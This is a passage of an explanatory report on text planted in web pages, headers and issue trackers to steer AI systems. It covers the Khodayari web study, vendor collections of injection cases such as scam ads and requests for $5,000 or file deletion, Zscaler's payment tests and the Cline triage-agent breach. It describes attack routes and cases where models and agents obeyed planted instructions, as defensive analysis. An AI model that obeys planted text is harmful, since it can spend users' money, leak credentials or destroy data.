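# Text planted in public sources to influence AI systems

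## How AI systems come to read text that anyone can write

Planted text is text that someone puts in a public place to change what an AI system says or does. The place may be a web page, a wiki, a forum, a software project's bug-report page, or the description of a downloadable software component. People may come across the text, but it is meant for AI readers. An AI reader is any AI system that takes in public text, such as a chatbot with web search or a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) that gathers material for a new model. Some AI readers are agents, which can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as write answers. People who plant text include fraudsters, advertisers, propagandists, security researchers, and website owners who want AI systems to leave their pages alone.

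In 2022, security researchers began to use the term "prompt injection" for attacks in which text from an untrusted source overrides a developer's instructions to a language model. They mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could also write instructions into a page that a system was likely to look up later, and so reach other people's assistants without any access to them. They named this indirect prompt injection and showed it working against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. These demonstrations used text that the researchers had planted themselves, and did not establish how often such an attack would succeed in ordinary use.

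### Three routes into a model

A model can encounter public text in its training data, in material retrieved before it answers, or while working as an agent. AI companies divide their web bots along roughly these lines. Anthropic has one bot that collects pages for training, one that improves its search results, and one that fetches pages when a user's question calls for them. It also hosts browsers in which its Claude models carry out tasks. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for visits that a user triggers.

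In training, a developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Text planted in this training data works slowly, because it has no effect until the company trains and releases a new model. Its influence is hard to trace, because what one page contributed is mixed in with everything else. The influence is also hard to undo, because deleting the page does not change a model that has already learned from it, and a site owner who blocks Anthropic's training crawler is asking the company to leave out only the site's future material.

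A retrieval system is software that finds documents and places them in a model's context before the model answers. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it produces an answer or an action. The retrieved page enters the context more or less word for word and the model's parameters don't change, so planted text matters only while the retrieval system keeps finding it and choosing it over other pages. Whoever planted the text has to compete for a place in the context, much as advertisers compete for the top of a search page.

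In live reading, an agent opens a page, a file or a bug report in the middle of a task, and what it finds there can change its next step. Planted text may not have to compete with other pages to be read, because the user has named the page or the agent has followed a link to it. The agent also reads the text while holding whatever permissions its user gave it, which makes live reading the most direct way for a planted sentence to cause an action. Site owners have less control over it as well, because although they can list the robots they don't want in a public file called robots.txt, OpenAI warns that those rules may not apply to visits a user starts.

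The routes overlap in practice. A chatbot that opens a page to answer a question is doing something between retrieval and live reading, and OpenAI may use a single crawl for both search and training where a site allows both. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report figures in *Content Independence Day, one year on* from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web and sells tools for controlling crawlers. In June 2026, training accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers that mix several purposes made up over 36% of activity, so a site owner often can't tell which route a page will take. Request counts are a poor measure of influence, because a search robot may fetch a page once and the page may then appear in thousands of answers.

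### One page in one context

Suppose a resident asks an assistant to summarise a council's web page about changes to rubbish collection. The assistant's developer has already instructed it to use plain English, keep it short and give no legal advice. The application then fetches the page and adds its text to the developer's instructions and the resident's request.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, treats the developer's instructions, the resident's request and the page as separate messages, each labeled by source. The page comes in as a "tool" message, the label for anything that a program returns. The application sets the labels, so the page's author can't simply choose one with more authority. But the model receives the labels and messages together as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which it then continues.

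Now suppose that someone has left a comment on the page asking AI systems to end every summary by recommending a certain bakery. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in that order has granted it, so the assistant should summarise the page and leave the bakery out.

A language model that reads a web page may not treat the text as data rather than as instructions. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or a number, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the typed value to the database separately,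 so that it never runs the value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and current models, he writes, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". Developers can mark the page as data and train the model to disregard commands inside it. This makes the model more likely to ignore them, perhaps much more likely, but it may still follow some.

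Stripping out everything that looks like a command would not help either. A council page is full of commands, such as to put the bin out by seven or to apply for a larger one before the end of the month. The assistant should report these to the resident. But if the resident asks it to apply for the larger bin by following the steps on the page, it should carry out some of those commands itself. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Readable Before Actionable* that a command's authority depends on its role in the task and not on its wording. They found that small open models register this difference internally but can still be misled.

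The *Model Spec* includes a harder case, in which a user tells the assistant to carry out the steps on a company wiki page that an intruder has altered. Because the user has granted the page authority, the rule about tool messages no longer settles what the assistant should do. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that the steps would weaken the company's security, and to ask before going on. This depends on the assistant's judgement, which an attacker will try to mislead.

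The companies that build these systems do not expect to solve the problem completely. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), and Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, takes the same view in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Even so, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. That count can't include attacks that nobody noticed, but it is consistent with how the companies say they train their models.

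### Instructions and claims

The bakery comment is a planted instruction. Another commenter might plant a claim instead, writing falsely that the council has moved collections on one street from Tuesday to Thursday. The claim contains no command, so an assistant asked to report what the page says would still repeat it even if it ignored every command on the page.

Planted instructions and planted claims need different defences. The useful test for an instruction is whether its author has any right to direct the assistant. A stranger in a comment section has none, so the assistant can ignore a request to recommend a bakery without judging the bread. A claim has to be judged on evidence, such as who wrote it, whether that person would know, and whether other sources agree. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its models,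 covers the two separately. It says Claude should treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not as commands it must obey, and should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. The first defence doesn't replace the second, because an assistant that ignores every planted instruction can still give a resident the wrong bin collection day.

Claims and instructions are not always easy to tell apart. OpenAI has found that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretences. One attack that outside researchers reported to it in 2025 was written as an ordinary office email, with a plausible background for the request and a claim that the assistant already had permission to carry it out. It worked half the time in testing. The claim of permission had the effect of an instruction, and OpenAI concedes that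 detecting such attacks is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A false claim can also do harm without any accompanying instruction, if an agent acts on it. For example, a wrong account number on a web page is enough to misdirect a payment. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports that researchers at the laboratory conclude that people who secure agents have to treat the entire information environment as a potential threat. This seems right as a description of the risk, but it is very broad as a programme because it covers every error on the web. It is still worth asking in each case whether the planted text contained an instruction or only a false claim.

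### Data voids

Checking a claim against other sources works only if there are other sources. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries that turn up little or nothing. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) extends it to search terms for which the available material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its plainest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a search term for a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather and property services generate automatically for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for it. Someone who wrote a new page about the town and made a small effort to improve its ranking could probably have got it onto the first page of results. On Bing, users looked at the second page for fewer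 than 3% of queries.

A data void can also open suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had managed to link the killer's name to the left-wing label "Antifa" in search results and autocomplete suggestions. Journalists then wrote about the rumour, some to debunk it, and their headlines spread it further.

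Golebiewski and boyd were writing about people who use search engines, and they give telling examples of data voids but don't estimate how common they are. Their reasoning also applies to AI systems. A retrieval system can only choose from pages that exist, so where few reliable ones exist, a single planted page may supply most of the model's information. Users may also be worse off than with a search engine, because they can see when a page of search results is thin, whereas a chatbot can turn one bad source into a fluent paragraph. Street-level rubbish collection in a small district is a likely data void, because the council may be the only one that has ever written about it.

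Removing bad pages doesn't close a data void, because someone can always write more. Golebiewski and boyd recommend filling it with good material, which is slow and has to be done by people who know the subject.

### Outsiders and owners

The person who praised the bakery was an outsider posting on the council's site. Outsiders write comments, reviews, wiki edits and bug reports on platforms that other people run. Their text can benefit from the platform's reputation, since an AI system that trusts the council's site may also trust the comments below the notice. However, the platform can delete what they wrote and close their accounts.

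An owner who plants text on their own site has no moderator to remove it, and any complaint to the site goes to the person who planted it. Some owners want to promote themselves, and others want to protect their content or find out which of their visitors are machines. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched over a billion web addresses for planted instructions and found that site operators had written most of the ones it could confirm. It counted commenters separately, along with people who supply a job advertisement or product listing to a platform and control that entry but not the site around it. The intruder in OpenAI's wiki example doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because they are an outsider who has gained an owner's powers. The remedy in that case is the same as for any other break-in.

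### Four questions about any case

Accounts of planted text often confuse an attempt with its effect. Whether someone planted text, whether an AI system read it, whether the system complied, and whether harm followed are separate questions, and answering yes to one does not establish the next.

Tutorials and news stories quote the same phrases that attackers use, so finding such a phrase on a page does not prove that someone planted it to influence an AI system. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only about half of some 31,000 matches as real instructions to machines. It is also hard to establish whether a model read the text. A site's records may show that a robot fetched the page, but the software that prepares pages for a model can drop parts of them, and a retrieval system may fetch a page and then use a different one. There is usually even less evidence about training data, since companies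 rarely publish lists of the pages they used.

The best way to show compliance is to run the same task many times with and without the planted text. A model's compliance rate is the share of trials in which it follows a planted instruction. A single screenshot shows that a model can comply but gives little evidence of how often it does. For a planted claim, the closest equivalent to compliance is repeating the claim as true or acting on it, and researchers have to rule out that the system picked up the same idea elsewhere.

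Harm depends largely on what the system was allowed to do. David C describes the worst case as anything an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. The council assistant can only write, so if it follows the planted comment, the resident gets an unwanted advertisement for bread. An agent with full access to the resident's email could fail in the same way and send private letters to a stranger. Planted text can cause some harm even if every AI reader ignores it, because somebody at the council still has to find the bakery comment and take it down.

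## Hidden instructions on public web pages

The most detailed public count of planted instructions on the web comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a free archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. Their half contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). To collect more examples, they added 3,346 pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet.

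The researchers used software to search for 3,963 phrases of the kind people use to override a model's instructions, and found 31,206 candidates. After review, they kept 15,387 planted instructions, which appeared on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts.

### How common planted instructions are

Such instructions are rare. Most of the affected hosts came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers had searched for pages that already contained a suspicious phrase, so the combined total makes planted instructions look more common than they are. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), a blog's critical reading of the study, uses only the Common Crawl pages. Of those, 9,676 pages on 285 hosts contained a confirmed instruction, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

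The real number is higher, though nobody knows by how much. The search could find only the phrases on its list, so it would miss instructions in images and many of those in unusual wording or in languages other than English. Common Crawl does not copy pages behind a login, and a site could keep planted text out of the archive by showing it only to AI agents. The search also leaves out planted claims, which contain no command to match.

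Just over half of the confirmed instructions (7,887) were in HTTP headers, short pieces of technical information that a server sends along with a page. Human visitors don't see headers, and an AI system receives them only if the software that fetches the page passes them on. The researchers reviewed matches in page text in several steps, but they accepted every match in a header as genuine because there is no ordinary reason for such phrases to appear there. trackr.live finds this plausible but notes that a test server or a copied configuration file could also produce a match. The large share of headers is also due in large part to where the researchers looked. They found planted headers on 1,640 hosts, but Common Crawl supplied only 285 affected hosts of any kind, so at least 1,355 of the 1,640 came from Censys and Shodan.

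Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, avoided that problem by reading headers only from Common Crawl. The scan covered 217 million page responses, a tenth of the September 2026 snapshot, and found 7,959 sites with a header written for AI systems. On 7,271 of them, a header pointed to another resource, such as a file the site publishes for machines. Only 30 sites tried to give the AI system orders, 22 of them as pranks. Another 1,709 sites matched the keywords without addressing AI systems. The low count is more credible because Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents and has little reason to understate the problem.

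Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's robot as one. A site that can do this could also give people and machines different pages, though the headers don't show whether any site did.

In *AI threats in the wild*, Brunner, Liu and Pande (2026) of Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots for well-known prompt injection phrases to look for a trend over time. They had Google's Gemini model judge the intent behind each match, then checked the results by hand. Most matches from a simple search were educational material about prompt injection. The genuine examples included pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away, a few attempts to steal data and a number of attempts to destroy files.

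The malicious examples were crude. Brunner and colleagues mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and they saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots, and Google expects such attempts to grow in scale and sophistication.

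That may well be right, but the 32% rise is weak evidence for it. Google published no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. If the counts are small, one website with many planted instructions could account for the whole change. Khodayari and colleagues found 16 hosts with more than a hundred each.

### Copied wording and long-lived pages

People who plant instructions mostly copy them. Khodayari and colleagues replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders and grouped texts that shared most of their significant words. This reduced the 15,387 instructions to 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the total. The most common template appeared 3,504 times on 2,722 pages, while 144 templates appeared only once. This repetition makes the common forms easy to recognise, but it may also make the search look more thorough than it was, because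 a list of known phrases finds copies more readily than original instructions.

About 78% of the instructions were in content that the site's owner controlled, 20% were in entries that other people had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions. The owners' share was slightly higher in the Common Crawl pages alone, at 80.6%, so the two extra sources do not explain why it is so large. However, the researchers classified the instructions by which part of a site they were in, and could not see who had put them there. trackr.live notes that an intruder, a plug-in or an advertising script can also put text in the owner's part of a page.

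At least 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors, and the researchers could confirm only 236 (1.5%) as plainly visible. Most of the rest had disappeared by the time they opened the live page. Planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job boards, web hosts, shops and phone companies had higher rates, even among some of the more popular sites, while banks and airlines had low rates.

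Many of these pages had carried their instructions for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained a planted instruction. The figure was 77% at six months and 66% at twelve.

These percentages were calculated by looking back from pages that still had the text in October 2025. They exclude pages whose owners had already removed it, so they overstate how long planted text usually lasts. When the researchers opened live pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions that had been in the main body of a page no longer appeared. Job listings had closed, forms had changed, and owners had taken material down. Some sites may also have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page, though they tried to rule this out by reloading pages and checking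 them by hand.

### What the instructions ask for

Two researchers sorted the instructions by purpose. One instruction can have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request to the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce nonsense or an enormous amount of text |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Leave personal details or copyrighted work alone |
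| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Give a sign that a machine is reading |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Abandon the current task, for no evident reason |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend, cite or praise something |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal confidential instructions or passwords |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the same websites often do both. The host counts for the two purposes add up to 3,659, but the study found only 2,042 affected hosts, so at least 1,617 carried both kinds of text. Many owners who try to fill a scraper's output with rubbish probably do so to keep the scraper away. A small, more serious part of the disruption category consists of 157 instructions for the AI system to run commands, most of them destructive.

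The defensive notices included 2,141 requests to leave personal information alone, spread across 1,501 hosts. Copyright notices were nearly as numerous but came from only 357 hosts, which the researchers take as a sign of larger publishers. The study probably undercounts both kinds, because the researchers searched for attempts to override a model's instructions, and a polite request not to train on a page would often not include one.

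Bot identification is a more active defence. An employer might add a line to a job advertisement asking any AI system to include a certain word in the application, so that the employer can spot automated applications. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 instructions of this type on 228 hosts, including in forums, support chats and sign-up forms. Another 598, on 18 hosts, were traps that asked the AI system to contact a particular address or otherwise reveal itself. These instructions also test whether AI systems comply, but the study did not have access to the site owners' results.

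Promotional instructions were less common. The researchers counted 542 demands that an AI system cite a page as its source, all from two hosts, and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Researchers can't learn much about promotional campaigns by counting instructions, because the campaigns may rely on ordinary praise with no command in it.

The most striking figure in the table is the low number of attempts at data theft, given how much security companies write about this danger. There were 13, of which nine asked an AI system to reveal its developer's instructions and four asked for passwords or similar secrets. The researchers think that most were aimed at customer-support systems, which often have access to company records. The search only looked for stock phrases in public text, so it may have missed more careful attempts. Still, 13 is very small compared with the several thousand notices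 from owners who don't want their pages scraped.

### How often models comply

To test whether the planted text works, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different instructions at random and took one page containing each. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. They then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarizing the page.

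Each format gave the model a different amount of information about the page. Plain text contained only the words. HTML, the code for web pages, also contained the markup that controls how the words appear. The raw response contained both the HTML and the headers. A snapshot was an outline of the page as a browser had displayed it.

| Format | Compliance rate | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
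| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of clues during conversion. HTML can indicate that a sentence is invisible to human visitors, and a model may treat such a sentence as suspicious. In plain text, a planted instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. Saxton (2026) demonstrates this in *Hidden prompts in web content* with a fake council page about bin collections that he published with six instructions for AI systems in it. The software that extracted the page's text dropped two of the instructions and passed the other four to the model in the same plain text as the collection days.

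Some of the compliance rates are low because the model often failed to produce an answer. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones failed because the page did not fit into the model's context. The researchers warn against interpreting these results as resistance to the hidden instructions.

The failures do not seem to account for the whole gap. Excluding them raises the compliance rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. However, the small models were the most likely both to fail on long pages and to comply on short ones, so the failed runs might have complied more often than the rest if they had finished. Snapshots make a better comparison because few of those runs failed, and their compliance rate was still 1.1%. But a snapshot may omit some text that is invisible to human visitors, so the model may not have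 received the instruction in some of those runs.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, complied in 4.2% of runs overall and in 8% of those with plain text. Large open models complied in 1.2% of runs, and medium-sized open models and closed models in 0.6%. The only closed models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, which together complied five times in 800 runs. With so few cases of compliance, the ranking among the stronger models doesn't mean much. The test included no models from Anthropic or Google.

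The closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of runs, and the small models did so in under 5%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction but still followed it, in some cases by switching to German or by giving the requested answer along with a warning about the page.

### What a summary cannot show about agents

Asking for a summary tests one step of an agent's work, without tools or later steps that could go wrong. An agent that can make payments may come across a planted request for money during a task where a payment seems natural, but its developer may also have required a person to approve payments. Khodayari and colleagues accept that real agents could be more or less susceptible than their results suggest, and they did not measure whether planted text that changed an answer would also change an action.

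Tests with agents have produced both higher and lower figures. Andrews reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's safeguards and 11.2% with them. Both rates are far above 3.9%, but the two tests measured different things. Anthropic tested attacks on an agent, while Khodayari and colleagues used text that people had left on web pages for many reasons.

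Andrews also tested planted headers on three of Anthropic's Claude models in October 2026, running them in the coding agent Claude Code. The models came across the headers during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was working, and did not act on them by default. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed the headers in seven of nine runs, though nine runs are too few for a reliable rate. The difference fits OpenAI's rule that text from a web page has no authority unless someone grants it. Here the user had granted it, probably without expecting the site to use it this way.

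Planted text can also succeed at one stage of an agent's work and fail at another. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, which trackr.live describes, Wang and Zhang tracked a marker through 950 runs with five models and recorded whether each model received it, stored it, passed it on and acted on it. All five received it, but Claude never wrote it to memory in 164 attempts. GPT-4o-mini passed it on 53% of the time. DeepSeek's result was 0% by one route and 100% by another, so an average over the two would be misleading.

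### Attempts at fraud and theft

The security companies Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler have published collections of the more alarming cases. All three sell products that they say protect against planted instructions, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. But they also list the addresses of the pages they found, which is good evidence that the attempts exist. The evidence that any of the attempts worked is much weaker.

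*Fooling AI Agents*, by Kaleli, Farooqi and colleagues (2026) of Palo Alto Networks, gives most space to a scam advertisement that the company first reported in December 2025. The page sold "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 planted instructions telling AI ad reviewers to approve the ad. The number suggests that the page's author was serious, since someone joking would be unlikely to write the same instruction so many ways. But the researchers know of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against an ad-checking system in use.

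The researchers describe twelve more pages. Four contained instructions meant to make an agent spend money by buying a subscription, making a donation, ordering running shoes or sending $5,000 to a stranger. One promoted a site that impersonated a betting company, and another contained a request for a company's contact details. The rest included instructions to delete data, praise a spa, recommend a job candidate or produce nonsense. They give no evidence that an agent complied with any of the twelve.

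Palo Alto Networks rates several of these cases "critical", its highest severity level. The company bases the rating on what the page's author asked for, because it has little information about which attempts succeed. One page's threat to delete every file on a computer is therefore rated critical, even though it seems to be the owner's revenge on scrapers. Across all the company's detections, the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%), but the company doesn't say how many detections there were.

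The company's data also conflict with the larger study on how often planted text is visible to people. Visible text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods Palo Alto Networks observed, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 1.5% of instructions as visible. Palo Alto Networks used data from its own customers and sensors rather than a public archive, and the two teams classified their material differently, so neither figure should be taken to represent the whole web.

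*Fooling AI Agents* opens with a notice asking AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it describes. The notice also meets this report's definition of planted text, and is a sensible use of it.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that Forcepoint's research team found. The most serious is again the one with the request for $5,000. Palo Alto Networks also lists that page, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice. Another page asked for donations, one asked for a secret key, and one told the AI system to delete files from what looks like a backup folder.

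Several of the other instructions are hard to see as attacks. One page owner asked for a poem instead of a summary. Another asked AI systems to credit him by name, suggest that readers contact him, and mention farm animals. The page with the request for a secret key also mentioned a "flag", the token that players look for in hacking contests, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Sewani describes everyone who wrote these instructions as an attacker and concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he shows no agent carrying out any of the ten instructions.

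Some press coverage went further than Forcepoint's findings. SC Media's *AI agents weaponized through indirect prompt injection intrusions* stated that the planted commands "allowed backup folder deletion", a payment of $5,000 and the exposure of a secret key. Forcepoint had found pages containing instructions to do these things, but nothing in Sewani's account shows that a folder was deleted, a payment made or a key exposed.

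Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by early July 2026, comes closest to demonstrating an effect. The company investigated a website posing as the documentation for a piece of software. Text on the page, some of it invisible to human visitors, told AI agents that they needed a three-dollar licence to fix an error and gave them a way to pay. The site's owner had tried to get it ranked high in search results for the software, and had linked to similar sites from ten projects on GitHub, a code-sharing service. One of those similar sites was the running-shoe page from Palo Alto Networks' list.

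Zscaler then built its own agent with tools for browsing and paying, set no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different models against the fake documentation. No real money was at stake. The agent paid with four of the models, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. This shows that text a stranger planted on the public web can get an agent to pay, which makes the scam more plausible than if nobody had tested it. But Zscaler reports how many models the agent paid with, not how often it paid with each over repeated trials, and an agent with an unlimited budget and no one to approve its purchases is an unusually easy target.

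Zscaler's second case was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained planted text instructing AI systems to treat it as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake site. The absence of the official page had much the same effect as a data void. The planted claim that the fake site was genuine probably mattered at least as much as the instruction to rank it first.

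Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although all of them come from its own test environment. It looked for signs of actual victims and found that the scammer's cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the price on the fake site, and the company suggests they may come from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so a person could have made even a payment that matched the price. No agent outside Zscaler's tests is known to have paid on the site or been taken in by the false DeBank page.

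The AI incident database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless records that the attacks made AI agents send payments and caused financial losses. The summary in the entry, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), is labelled as AI-generated.

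## Issue trackers and the Cline incident

An issue tracker is the public page of a software project where anyone can report a problem or request a feature. On GitHub, opening an issue requires only a free account. Developers call the work of reading new issues, labeling them, finding duplicates and replying triage. It is usually done by the project's maintainers, the people who look after the code, often without pay. Some projects now have an AI agent do the initial triage, so a stranger can get the agent to read their text by reporting a bug.

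Somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Planted text probably made this possible, but the public accounts do not include that text. By contrast, most of the planted instructions that researchers have found on ordinary web pages have no known effect.

### From a triage agent to an unauthorised release

Developers use Cline inside their code editors or from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a triage agent to the project's GitHub page to give people a first response and save themselves work. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, running through Claude Code GitHub Actions, Anthropic's software for using Claude in a project's automated jobs.

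Later that month the security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could plant text in an issue to take over the agent and, through it, reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes his attempts to tell the company. He sent a private report through GitHub and an email on 1 January 2026, wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January, and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February.

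Cline removed the triage agent that day, within half an hour by its own account, and began replacing its credentials. On 10 February someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked, and Khan passed the message on to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had now replaced all its publishing credentials and checked every release since 21 December. It said it had found nothing unauthorised and that users did not need to do anything.

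Cline was wrong about the credentials. It had deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. npm is the public registry from which developers download JavaScript packages, and a token is a string of characters that lets a program publish there without a password. Cline later explained that npm's management page had shown no active tokens.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline's advisory in the OSV vulnerability database, attributes the release to "an unauthorized party". Anyone who installed the new version also got OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. The rest of the package was identical to the previous release, according to the copy of the advisory hosted by the security company Miggo. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours after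 the unauthorised one, which it marked as deprecated at 11:30. Cline also revoked the token, having revoked the wrong one earlier.

OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code and that its editor extensions were never affected. The five million installations that Cline has advertised, and that Khan cited in his warning, were of those extensions, so if Cline is right, that figure overstates the scale of the incident. Still, the release installed an agent that users had not asked for, and whoever added it could have chosen a malicious program instead.

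Accounts that say 4,000 machines were affected probably go back to Likhith (2026) of StepSecurity, whose monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith reported about 4,000 downloads. One computer can download a package several times, and automated build systems and security scanners download packages too, so the figure doesn't show how many people ended up with OpenClaw. The security company Endor Labs, in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, considered the overall impact low despite the download count.

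### More permission than triage needs

An agent that sorts issues has to read them, add labels and perhaps post a reply. Cline's agent could also run commands, create and edit files, and open web pages. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. Few projects would give that much access to a new volunteer sorting bug reports, and even fewer would if the volunteer took instructions from the people filing them.

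Cline had restricted what the agent could do on GitHub, and Khan found that the only secret it could access directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. But the agent's ability to run commands undid much of that restriction. It ran in the same automated system as the jobs that publish Cline's software, and Khan identified a way to get from the agent to the job that publishes a test version every night. That job's credentials could also publish full releases, so an intruder could avoid the stricter controls on the main release process.

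The model's failure to ignore planted text was only part of the cause. If Cline's agent had been able only to read issues and attach labels, the same failure would have produced some wrong labels. Khan recommended similar limits, with the agent restricted to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needs, and test releases kept separate from real ones. A company can make both changes without waiting for a model that always ignores planted text.

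Cline removed the agent entirely and closed the path between its other automated jobs and its publishing jobs. Its npm releases now also carry evidence that they came from Cline's own jobs on GitHub. Endor Labs infers from the package's records that Cline already had a trusted publishing process and that the intruder bypassed it with a long-lived token. If so, the process gave little protection while that token still worked.

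Cline's slow handling of the report made matters worse. It received Khan's first message 39 days before he published, then removed the agent less than a day after he did. Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and that it was changing how it handles security reports.

### What Khan presumes about the intruder

Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the Cline project, using his own Anthropic account. Claude carried out his planted instruction every time, though he does not say how many times he tried. Cline agreed that the triage job's design needed tightening and confirmed that the exposed token was the one used on 17 February. This shows that the weakness existed and that somebody had obtained the token.

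They do not establish how that person obtained it. Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the weakness he reported. His main evidence is a series of odd failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, which resemble the traces left by a tool Khan had published to demonstrate this kind of attack. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

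The dates support him. The failures happened while the agent was running and nearly a week before Khan's post, so the intruder did not need that post to find the weakness. Another security company, Aikido, had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration. The anonymous email also suggests that someone had working credentials by 10 February. However, Khan does not identify an issue containing the planted text or a record of Claude following it. The person who tampered with the nightly job also may not be the person who published the release.

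Later accounts mostly leave out the "presumably". isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*, an entry in a list of security incidents, traces the token to the triage agent. A June 2026 article in The Hacker News states as fact that planted text in an issue let attackers steal the token. This is by far the most likely explanation. But the planting, the agent's reading of the text and its compliance are all inferred from the harm, so the Cline case should count as a probable example of an agent obeying planted text, not a documented one.

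### The same weakness in other companies' agents

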